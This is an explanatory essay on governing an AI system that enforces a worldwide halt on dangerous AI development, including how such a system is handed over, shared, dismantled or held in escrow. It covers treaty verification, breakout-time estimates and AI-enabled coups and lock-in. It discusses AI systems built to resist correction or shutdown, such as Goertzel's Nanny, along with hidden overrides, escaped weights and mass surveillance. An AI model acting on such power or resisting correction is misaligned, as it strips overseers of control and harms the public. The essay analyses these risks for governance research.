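# What should happen to an AI system that enforces a halt on dangerous AI development when its holders give up power?

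## What would be handed over after an AI-enforced halt?

In a hypothetical AI-enforced halt, one group uses a powerful AI system to stop everyone else from building AI that could cause a catastrophe. The idea comes from research on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Some researchers expect that several companies and governments will be able to build AI far more capable than people before anyone knows how to make it safe. If they are right, a careless project could cause such a disaster even if another project is careful.

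People who propose such a halt usually want it to be temporary, and want the group that imposes it to pass its power on afterwards to an institution with a better claim to govern, such as an international agency. In this handover, the group giving up power is the outgoing holder and the institution receiving it is the recipient. The outgoing holder will also possess the enforcing system, meaning the AI system that keeps dangerous development stopped, together with its hardware, data access and means of action. The recipient could inherit this system in working order, several holders could share it, or the outgoing holder could dismantle it.

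An institution that inherits the means to stop projects anywhere in the world might use them to make its rule permanent, an outcome researchers call lock-in. If nobody keeps the system, dangerous development may resume. No such system exists today, and few writers have addressed what should happen to one. Most of the evidence comes from related subjects, including the security of AI models, methods for dividing control among several parties, and the history of nuclear arsenals.

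### Pivotal acts and task AGI

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, class a successful halt as a "pivotal act". *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, uses the term for actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". "Pivotal" once applied to disasters as well, but by late 2021 researchers had narrowed it to good events that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or make that much more likely.

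The definition is strict because almost any useful work has some remote bearing on whether humanity survives, and Arbital's contributors wanted to stop people from calling ordinary good work pivotal on that ground. Curing cancer, for example, does not qualify. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces, each representing a superintelligence, with red aces for good outcomes and black aces for fatal ones. A card that changes the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is very welcome but not pivotal. The deck also contains a joker that permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace. A halt that never ended would correspond to this card, which Arbital classes as hugely significant but "not necessarily good".

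Arbital's candidate pivotal acts include a limited AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily" and with acceptable collateral damage. An enforcing system would do this job. The entry doesn't explain how the prevention would end or who would end it. It does list, as a borderline case, a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies. A recipient that inherited the whole enforcing system would become roughly that kind of government.

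The kind of AI that would carry out the act is a task AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a task AGI follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this type a "genie" and contrasts it with a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own authority. A genie may be easier to build safely for several reasons:

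- It can ask its users what they mean, before and during the work.
- Its developers can limit its abilities to what the task needs.
- Describing one job safely should be simpler than describing everything people value.

The drawback of a task AGI is moral hazard, because its users face temptation for as long as they use it. The makers of a sovereign face temptation mainly during development, when they may not yet have special power over anyone.

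Enforcing a halt doesn't fit Arbital's definition of a task well, because a task finishes and there will always be another data centre to check for forbidden projects. The temptation therefore lasts as long as the halt does, and a handover passes it to new people. An AI that acted once and then shut itself down would avoid this problem, but writers disagree about whether one act could be enough. *How sure are we that a “pivotal act” is (can be) safer* treats shutting down or staying on as a basic choice.

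The parties also cannot count on the system being too weak to abuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that nothing able to stop every other AGI from coming into existence is "passively safe in virtue of its weakness". *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes this argument with approval, but favours spreading the work of making the world safe over many institutions. The means of enforcement would then have several holders from the start, and might never be handed over all at once.

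In a discussion below Arbital's entry on task AGI, one critic objected that a genie needs a human decision at every medium-term or long-term step, which would soon become impractical. The critic preferred a system that predicts what its users would order and usually acts on the prediction. Such a system contains a working model of its users, so new owners would have to replace that model as well as the passwords.

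### MIRI's sequence and Soares's argument

MIRI (2017), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, set out in a fundraising post how it thought a good outcome would most likely come about. The post works backwards from the goal. In order of time, the sequence runs as follows:

1. A project with a technical lead and very high standards of safety builds a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with no more ability than the job requires.
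2. The project has the system carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks, and the resulting technology ends the acute risk period, the time during which some project could cause a catastrophe by building unsafe advanced AI.
3. A stable period follows, in which people improve their knowledge and judgement and perhaps solve the alignment problem for fully autonomous systems.
4. Only then does humanity decide what it wants its long-run future to be.

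The order matters because MIRI expected catastrophic results if people made irreversible decisions under time pressure, while AI still threatened them. It thought that anyone who rushed to lock in one idea of the best future would probably get both the idea and its execution wrong. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that the list was the course of events MIRI would find least surprising if things went well. It was not a plan for MIRI itself, which was not trying to develop AGI.

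The word "minimal" in the sequence matters for the handover because a system with few abilities beyond its task gives a later owner less to misuse. Bensinger added, however, that a good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turned out much smarter than its developers intended, so a recipient could not assume its abilities were limited.

The second is the standard that MIRI set for the people in charge. The project needed "trustworthy command". Bensinger explained that this meant, among other things, that everyone in the chain of command understands the danger, and that non-technical leaders cannot interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abort the project. In 2017, MIRI knew of no project that met all its conditions. It set no comparable conditions for whoever would hold power during the stable period, and left open what would happen to the AGI once the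 acute risk was over.

Nate Soares, who was MIRI's executive director in 2017, responded in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) to critics who had asked him whether a small part of humanity should really have so much control over the future. He conceded that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but argued that without one, preventing the catastrophe falls to whoever is in a position to do it. Those people must not decide directly how the future goes, he argued, but should stabilise the situation and then pass that question to "some healthy process that allows for moral growth". He asked readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had been able to fix their own morals in place for the next 2,000 years.

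Soares was fairly optimistic about this second step because, once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, people can take as long as they need to compare the options. He also thought that a group careful enough to solve alignment would probably be careful enough to see the moral hazard, and he noted that every serious alignment researcher he knew of was trying to avoid it. That last observation is weak evidence about a handover, because those researchers had no such power at the time and their behavior isn't evidence of the recipient's character.

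A commenter on the essay objected that no neutral process exists. Any procedure for letting values develop favours some over others, so whoever picks the procedure influences the result anyway. A defender of Soares replied that people's moral views may converge on the questions that matter most, and that people who merely differ in taste can live differently side by side. The objection becomes more practical with the enforcing system, because the outgoing holder chooses both a recipient and whether that recipient starts out with the means to police the world's computers. Having those means would make an assembly a very different institution, even if its constitution stayed the same.

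MIRI has since changed its approach. In its 2024 strategy update, it repeated Soares's 2020 judgement that the research effort it began in 2017 had "largely failed", and said its main hope was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not yet agree to that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capability to shut down a dangerous project or impose an indefinite moratorium on the whole field. Governments would then control enforcement from the start, so no company would have to surrender it. They would still need to decide what to do with the enforcement apparatus when the halt ended or when the body running the apparatus changed. MIRI also acknowledged that regulators might have trouble telling when it had become safe to go ahead, which makes it hard to set a date for either event.

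### Goertzel's AI Nanny

One early design included a handover. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a system that would hold back the Singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology driven by superhuman AI, until people had worked out how to make it go well. He called the system a nanny because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves.

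The Nanny would be smarter than people, by about as much as people are smarter than apes, though Goertzel called this only "mildly superhuman". It would have access to worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world. It would control a very large force of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings. Its designers would give it these goals in advance:

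- strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a mandate to give up its control of the world, within 200 years, to an AI more intelligent than itself
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of basic goods
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals
- a strong inhibition against actions that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand
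- a mandate to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it was misreading its goals

In this plan, the Nanny hands over its surveillance and robots to another AI, not to a parliament, agency or government, and humans have no formal part in approving the successor. The only stated requirement is that the successor be more intelligent, although Goertzel clearly hoped that people would spend the two centuries learning how to build a good one. To learn this, they would need to do advanced AI research under the Nanny's supervision, so the Nanny would have to distinguish work on its replacement from work on a dangerous rival.

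Goertzel admitted that 200 years was somewhat arbitrary. If people solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which he thought tolerable because life under a working Nanny would be pleasant. If they had not solved it after 200, they could relaunch the Nanny for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. That would require someone who had kept a usable copy and had the authority to start it, and Goertzel did not say who that would be.

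He also considered whether the developers might secretly install an override so that the Nanny obeyed only them. He granted that they could, but thought they would have good reason not to, because if others suspected an override, some of them would probably capture and torture the developers to get the password. He also argued that an open, international and democratic development process would make the problem less likely. This second answer is better, because fear of torture deters only developers who expect to be suspected, and honest developers would face the same danger if they were falsely suspected.

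The inhibition that stops an ambitious owner from rewriting the Nanny's built-in goals would also stop a responsible owner from correcting them. Goertzel imagined a critic asking what would happen if somebody discovered a fatal flaw in the approach shortly after the Nanny started, when it was too late to undo the mistake, and he answered only "Oops." In a later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he described a Nanny that might delay the Singularity or might forestall it forever. Whether control ever passes on therefore depends on a choice its designers make at the outset.

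Other researchers doubted that the Nanny would be easier to make safe than the AI it was supposed to hold back. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) cite Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that a safe Nanny would require solving almost all the safety problems of self-improving AI. Turchin and his colleagues add that the proposal does not settle how the Nanny would gain worldwide power. Goertzel had mentioned that one party might seize power or that the most powerful governments might cooperate. If governments cooperate to create the system, a plausible recipient exists before the halt begins. If one party seizes power, somebody would have to find or build a recipient while that party was already in control.

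### The parts of an enforcing system

Goertzel described the Nanny as a single system, but Turchin and colleagues separated the surveillance network from the intelligence that runs it. At the lowest of their four levels, a distributed surveillance system with little intelligence enforces a ban on self-improving AI. At the second, a large international project supplies an AI with extensive stored knowledge that can run the network. The third level is a network of narrow AIs acting as police, and the fourth is Goertzel's superhuman Nanny. A recipient could in principle keep the surveillance network without the more powerful AI.

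For a handover, the system can be divided further into six parts. The weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training that determine how it behaves, and anyone with access can copy them like any other file. The computing hardware is the chips and data centres that run the model. Surveillance feeds supply data on such things as chip sales, electricity use and network traffic. The means of action are whatever the system uses to stop a project it has found, from remote commands that disable chips to robots or police. Command keys are the passwords and cryptographic credentials that the system requires before it accepts an order. The sixth part is the staff who know how to run the system, repair it and tell a real alarm from a false one.

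Each part can be handled differently. Suppose a company has imposed a halt with its government's backing and is now handing over to a new treaty agency with five member states. The parties might agree on the following terms.

| Part | What the parties do with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company deletes every copy | The agency relies on simpler detection software and human analysts |
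| Computing hardware | Three member states each host a third | No host can run the whole operation alone |
| Surveillance feeds | The agency inherits them | Monitoring continues without a gap |
| Means of action | The agency keeps the power to disable chips remotely; the company scraps its robots | The agency can stop a data centre but cannot occupy one |
| Command keys | Each member state holds one, and an order needs three | No single state can order a shutdown |
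| Staff | The agency hires them for two years | The agency has time to train its own people |

This agency could still enforce a halt, perhaps less well, without owning the AI that imposed it. If instead the agency inherited the weights and hardware but the company cut off the surveillance feeds, the agency would be poor at finding forbidden projects but would own a highly capable AI it could use for other purposes. "Handing over the system" and "shutting it down" are therefore incomplete descriptions until the parties specify which components they mean.

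### Inheritance, sharing, dismantling and escrow

Inheritance means the recipient takes over the enforcing system in working order. The halt continues without interruption, and the recipient gets all of the system's capabilities, along with any faults or hidden features the outgoing holder left in it.

Sharing means that several holders each control part of the system or part of the permission to use it. In the example, the machines are spread over three countries, and permission is divided among five keyholders, three of whom must agree before the system acts. Requiring any *k* of *n* holders to agree is called threshold control. Sharing and inheritance can look alike on paper, because an international agency is itself a group of members. They differ in who can give an effective order. If the agency's director can command the system alone, the agency has inherited it, however many states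 sit on the board.

Dismantling means that the parties shut the system down and destroy the parts that would be hard to replace. Switching off a data centre achieves little if a copy of the weights survives and can run in another. Deleting the weights achieves more, but staff who remember how they trained the model might be able to train another.

Escrow is a middle option between keeping the system and destroying it. The parties switch the system off but keep it sealed, so that they can restart it under agreed conditions. Goertzel's idea of launching the Nanny a second time would need a similar arrangement. An escrow agreement has to specify who guards the sealed parts, what event permits a restart and who decides that the event has occurred. While the system is off, something else has to enforce the halt, such as a treaty with inspectors, and the guardians hold something that many governments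 would want.

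## Would the halt hold without the system?

In one well-known example of a pivotal act, an AI melts all the GPUs in the world and then shuts down. GPUs are the chips that companies use to train and run most advanced AI. The example assumes that a halt could outlast the AI that imposed it. People who like the example value the AI's single, limited task and the concrete description of how the act would change the world.

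In an online discussion of pivotal acts, a critic argued that melting the GPUs once would not be enough, because people would build more. The AI would have to keep melting them until some better arrangement took over. The owners of the GPUs would try to stop it, so it would need either government support or to be very hard to stop. The critic added that somebody must still be able to stop it eventually, because otherwise people might learn how to build aligned AI but never be able to use it, and humanity would lose most of the value of its future.

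It is hard to design a system that resists angry chip owners but obeys a legitimate order to stop. Strong government support makes the problem easier, since the system then has less to resist. But governments that strongly support a halt might be able to enforce it themselves.

How long one round of melting would delay dangerous AI development depends on whether the chip factories survive. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the world gave up both its AI chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks). If the AI melted only the chips, the factories could start replacing them at once.

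Another suggestion in the online discussion was that the AI could show governments how easily it could have done terrible harm, get them to ban further research, and then shut itself down, leaving nothing behind except their change of mind. A sceptic answered that governments that had watched an AI nearly take over might build their own, because each would suspect the others of rushing ahead and believe it could do a better job. Governments would therefore need some way to check on one another to keep a ban going.

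### A treaty enforced by people

Scher and his colleagues at MIRI wrote their estimate as part of a draft treaty that tries to provide those checks. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs by consensus, and a technical body handles daily operations. No part of the treaty depends on an AI system more capable than people.

The treaty limits training by the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses:

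- It bans runs of more than 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Runs below 10^22 need no permission.
- For models that already existed when the treaty began, it bans further training of more than 10^23 operations.

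Governments can't enforce these limits unless they know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Within 120 days, each country must register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility if it isn't already in one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

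The number 16 comes from calculating how long a cluster would take to reach the compute limits. Under realistic but favourable conditions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations a second, so they reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could therefore break the reporting rule in a week, but would need two years to train a banned model from scratch. The limit on modifying old models is easier to break than the ban on training new ones, because 16 chips reach 10^23 operations in 73 days and a violator could start from a model that anyone can download.

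Inspectors check what the chips at the declared facilities are doing. They can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They can also require slow network cables, because with 2025 methods training a model needs far more communication between chips than running a finished one. If inspectors can't tell what a facility is doing, its operators must switch the chips off.

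The draft also bans some research, including work on more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and methods for spreading a training run over many small sites. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models.

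When somebody suspects a violation, the Council can order an inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours. If a violator persists, countries can escalate from sanctions to cyber sabotage, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes. A country that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before it goes.

The Council orders inspections by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by having both countries run independent verification with their own intelligence services. An enforcing system that answered to neither country would not face such a veto, which is one reason some people might want to keep it and others might fear it.

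### Which tasks might need advanced AI?

Governments already do much of this work in other fields without advanced AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's nuclear forces despite deep distrust, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of the START I treaty. Human inspectors could also watch the factories in the AI chip supply chain, which depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs.

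Smaller hidden projects are harder to find. Scher and his colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. An AI that could compare sales records, electricity use and internet traffic across the world might find small clusters that analysts would miss, especially if their owners had linked them over the internet.

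Judging research may be harder still. The draft allows work on medical diagnosis or self-driving cars but bans work that would make general-purpose AI more capable, and the same technique can serve both purposes. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge of the field. An AI could read far more papers and code than a panel of experts. But it would have to understand AI research well to recognise a dangerous idea, and a violator would want to steal a model with that ability.

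Officials would face a similar problem of volume if they had to monitor inference. The draft leaves existing models running because, as of August 2025, they did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If a model could do that, inspectors would have to know what each chip was computing as well as whether it was being used for training. AI companies already screen conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and his colleagues do not know how complete the screening is or whether it would work on more capable models.

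The draft gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That is fast enough if a forbidden project takes months, but it might not be if the project uses AI to do its research.

Some of these tasks require less capable AI than others. An agency could screen sales records with a modest model that would be of little use to a dictator, and leave the decisions to people. The full enforcing system is hardest to replace when the violator is small, skilled and fast.

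### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect at once, but warned that progress in AI could undermine it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, worked through how that could happen. Barnett, also of MIRI, sorts the dangers into four groups:

- **Hardware:** Smugglers, military programmes or new factories could put too many chips beyond the reach of inspectors, or chip owners could learn to fool the monitoring.
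- **Training limits:** Developers could find ways to train dangerous models with less computing, or on many small clusters at once.
- **Dangerous models:** Somebody could train a catastrophically dangerous model, after which controlling training is no longer enough.
- **Politics:** The public could come to depend on AI, companies could lobby against restraint, or rival powers could refuse inspections.

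Of these changes, Barnett rates fooling the monitors, company influence and refusal of inspections as reversible. He rates progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn a better method, and says the same about training or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model. He adds that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, so governments may recognise one only after passing it.

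Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that could substantially help to build a directly harmful system, or could be modified to do so. An AI capable of policing the world's AI research would very probably qualify. Barnett's main plan doesn't need to restrict inference because it assumes that no such model exists yet. After a handover, at least one would have existed, so the recipient would face a harder situation even if the outgoing holder had shut the system down.

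The difficulty is that running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett notes that a company may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train an advanced model, but a cluster of a few GPUs can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a copy of the enforcing system or of a similar model escaped, its new owner could run it without a data centre large enough for satellites to see.

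The period of AI enforcement could still help the recipient in other ways. While the system runs, it can help governments find smuggled chips and keep new ones in declared facilities, so that inspectors take over a complete register of chips. If governments leave this work to the AI and build no inspectorate of their own, they will gain little except time.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to go from starting a forbidden project to having dangerous AI. A halt holds against that violator if

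time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < breakout time.

An enforcing system matters because it might shorten all three terms on the left. Without it, people have to act fast enough by themselves or slow breakout down. A system in escrow would help only if its guardians could restart it within the same window.

Progress in algorithms shortens breakout time because it reduces the computation that a given ability requires. If dangerous training takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will take C/g^t operations after t years. Nobody knows the true value of C, but suppose for illustration that it is 10^26. If g is 6, the requirement after three years is 10^26/216, or about 4.6 × 10^23. If g is 1.5, it is 10^26/3.375, or about 3 × 10^25.

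The following table turns those numbers into computing time, using the speed per chip that Scher and his colleagues assume.

| Size of hidden cluster | Today (10^26) | After 3 years at 1.5-fold a year | After 3 years at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 117 days | 35 days | 13 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 years | 11 months | 5 days |
| 100 H100s | 32 years | 9 years | 8 weeks |
| 16 H100s | 200 years | 59 years | 11 months |

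Suppose inspectors take 20 days to notice a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, the complaint and inspection take six more, and the shutdown takes another four, for a total of 30 days. The halt would hold today with almost three months to spare, and would barely hold after three years of slow progress. After three years of fast progress, the violator would finish on the first day. By then, a cluster of 100 chips would need eight weeks, but inspectors might take much longer than 20 days to find one so small.

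The training limits also become less effective as dangerous models take less compute to train. If the illustrative requirement falls sixfold a year, it drops below the treaty's 10^24 limit after about two and a half years, and approved training runs could then produce dangerous models. After a little over five years it reaches 10^22, which 16 unregistered chips can do in a week. If it falls 1.5-fold a year, it reaches those levels after about 11 and 23 years. The technical body could lower the limits as the requirement fell, but each reduction would bring smaller clusters under inspection, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

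Real breakout times could be longer or shorter than these. A project that starts with nothing has to obtain chips, power and skilled staff before it can train anything, and inspectors may notice those preparations. A government that already has a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could expel the inspectors and perform 10^26 operations in 12 days. Other governments would detect the violation immediately, so they would have most of those 12 days to agree on a response and carry it out.

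Scher and his colleagues mention two ways to gain time against an open violation of this kind: switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Destroying the chips would lengthen breakout time much more, but Scher and his colleagues did not think this was clearly worth losing the use of existing AI.

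### How fast is progress, and how much would a research ban slow it?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. The draft treaty relies on an older estimate of threefold, and the estimates Barnett collected range from threefold to 60-fold. At 60-fold, the requirement in the example would fall below the treaty's limit in just over a year.

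Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. If dangerous AI is only slightly more capable than those models, 10^26 may be too high a starting figure.

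Progress may have sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 models OpenAI trained since 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further to be useful. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Efficiency did not necessarily grow seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computing power.

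In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. This would also be worrying for a halt, because researchers could accumulate ideas for years without testing them at scale, and a violator could then use all of them in a single run. Breakout time would drop suddenly, surprising inspectors who relied on the yearly average.

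According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an independent monitoring group found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before. A halt would presumably prevent that kind of speedup by ending large training runs.

A ban on research should slow progress in algorithms. Most researchers want legal, paid work, and the treaty would stop employers from funding banned research and journals from publishing it. The few who continued in secret would have fewer colleagues to learn from. They would also have fewer chips for experiments, and Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

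Nobody has measured how large this effect would be, so the rate of 1.5-fold a year is an assumption. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing requirement by a factor of 7.2. One such discovery in a secret laboratory would equal nearly five years of progress at the 1.5-fold rate. The ban would also be much less effective if AI could do the research, because interviews and employment records cover only people.

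The rules must cover every kind of training, too. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. The draft treaty avoids this gap by counting reinforcement learning as training.

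Breakout time also depends on what a violator already has, and publicly available models are not far behind the best. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model first reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about 4.4 months, using a different measure.

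These lags differ from breakout times because the companies behind the open-weight models worked legally with large clusters, and the proprietary developers may have had better models that they kept private. But a halt would not remove models that people had already downloaded. If the halt began three months after the first dangerous model appeared, a similar model might already be on thousands of computers, and neither inspectors nor an enforcing system could easily remove it. If the halt began earlier, violators could still build on a strong model and skip most of the training that the table assumes.

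### Handback and the loss of human skill

Even if the treaty would work in principle, the recipient needs people who can run it. In 2026, people who discussed putting AI in charge of important decisions ("handoff") also began to discuss returning those decisions to people ("handback"). One writer thought a handback likely enough that governments should not dismantle their own decision-making institutions while AI is in charge.

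A reader replied that keeping the institutions would not be enough, because they could stay intact while their staff forgot how to do the work. Under handoff, people mostly answer the AI's questions and review its proposals. Reviewing someone else's plan exercises part of a person's judgement, but gives no practice in making a plan, choosing under pressure and carrying out the choice. People also learn to judge difficult work by doing some themselves, and they tend to hand over the most demanding decisions first, which are the ones that taught them most.

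The reader also argued that nobody would notice the decline, because reviewers can sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the work, and there are no failures to reveal the loss as long as the AI does well. Paying people to maintain a skill that the AI has made unnecessary will also look like waste. The reader offered no data and did not say how to prevent the decline, but the argument applies well to an enforcing system, since a successful halt leaves reviewers few violations to practise on.

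In the breakout condition, lost skill lengthens the time people take to detect, decide and stop. An agency that could have found a hidden cluster in 20 days when the halt began might take 60 days after a decade of watching the AI do it. Its rules and budget would look the same, but the breakout time would probably be shorter by then.

The outgoing holder and the recipient could guard against this while the system is still running. Inspectors could handle a share of real cases from start to finish, with the AI watching only for serious mistakes. A separate team could hide test clusters for the inspectors to find, and record how long they took at each stage. The parties could also compare these times with their estimate of breakout time before deciding whether to switch the system off.

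## What power would an institution gain by inheriting the system whole?

If human inspectors turn out to be too slow, the outgoing holder can leave the enforcing system running and give it to the recipient. The main advantage is that enforcement never stops. Even a short gap could matter once breakout time has fallen to days or hours. Someone who knew the handover date could have chips ready and start a training run as soon as the old system was shut down.

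The recipient also avoids having to build a replacement. If it started without the system and later needed one, its engineers would have to train a very capable AI in a hurry, probably while somebody was already breaking the halt. They might repeat mistakes that the outgoing holder had corrected years before. The recipient would also have to convince other governments that its crash programme to build advanced AI was meant only to enforce the halt.

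A single owner is also easier to hold to account. If the system shuts down a hospital's computers by mistake or misses a secret laboratory, everybody knows who is responsible, whereas several holders could blame one another. But accountability requires that somebody can punish the owner, and the owner of a system that enforces the halt may become very hard to punish.

There is also a case for making some arrangements last. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a society may need some stability to keep bad values from taking over permanently. They see some merit in an institution that resists every change except those people endorse, such as the results of votes or moral reflection. They add that any civilisation might need extensive surveillance to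 prevent worldwide destruction, so a recipient that refused the system might still have to accept such surveillance.

### What else could the means of enforcement do?

The tools that enforce a halt worldwide can be used for much more than the halt. At full strength, the system needs surveillance, access to other people's computers, physical force, and AI that nobody else is allowed to have.

The sales and network records that help the system find a small hidden cluster could also show who funds an opposition party. To enforce a ban on research, it may have to read researchers' messages to one another, and the same access could show which officials talk to journalists. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that governments often have legal powers they do not fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use those powers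 fully against selected opponents.

A regime could go further and assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman noted that in 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, rented for $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy, and there were only enough chips to watch a few million. But the price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold in a decade. Another such decade would cut the annual cost to between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion, and AI could make the world much richer in the meantime. They thought a stable regime would need far less surveillance than this.

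If a country refuses to cooperate, the system may have to hack into its data centres. An AI that can break into a secret AI laboratory's computers could probably also get into banks, power grids and military networks. Davidson and his colleagues are especially worried about armies that have replaced soldiers with AI-controlled robots, because an attacker could disable some of the robots and take command of the rest. If one developer's AI designed most of the robots, they may all share the same flaws.

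The system may also need drones, robots or troops to stop a project that it cannot switch off remotely. A fairly small force can threaten a government, since plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other units from intervening. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that governments judge an automated factory by what it could produce, whatever its owners intend. By that standard, governments should judge a police force of general-purpose robots as a potential army.

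The halt itself would give the institution a monopoly on advanced AI. A company with the best AI for strategy, persuasion and weapons design can normally expect rivals to catch up, but a halt forbids them from trying, and the enforcing system stops any that do. The institution could also use the system's computers for other work. Davidson and his colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company could probably run millions or billions of copies of an AI that matches a human worker, if each copy needs no more computation than a brain.

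Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what the first project to build AGI might do if its AI quickly improved itself to superintelligence. The project might automate nearly all of the economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. The owner of a working enforcement system can already prevent others from developing superintelligence. How many of the other things the owner could do depends on how capable the system is, and on whether it stops projects with its own robots or by asking the local police to act.

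### How could control become permanent?

Rulers with all these means could still die, lose a war or fall out with their generals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to remove most of the weaknesses that have ended earlier regimes.

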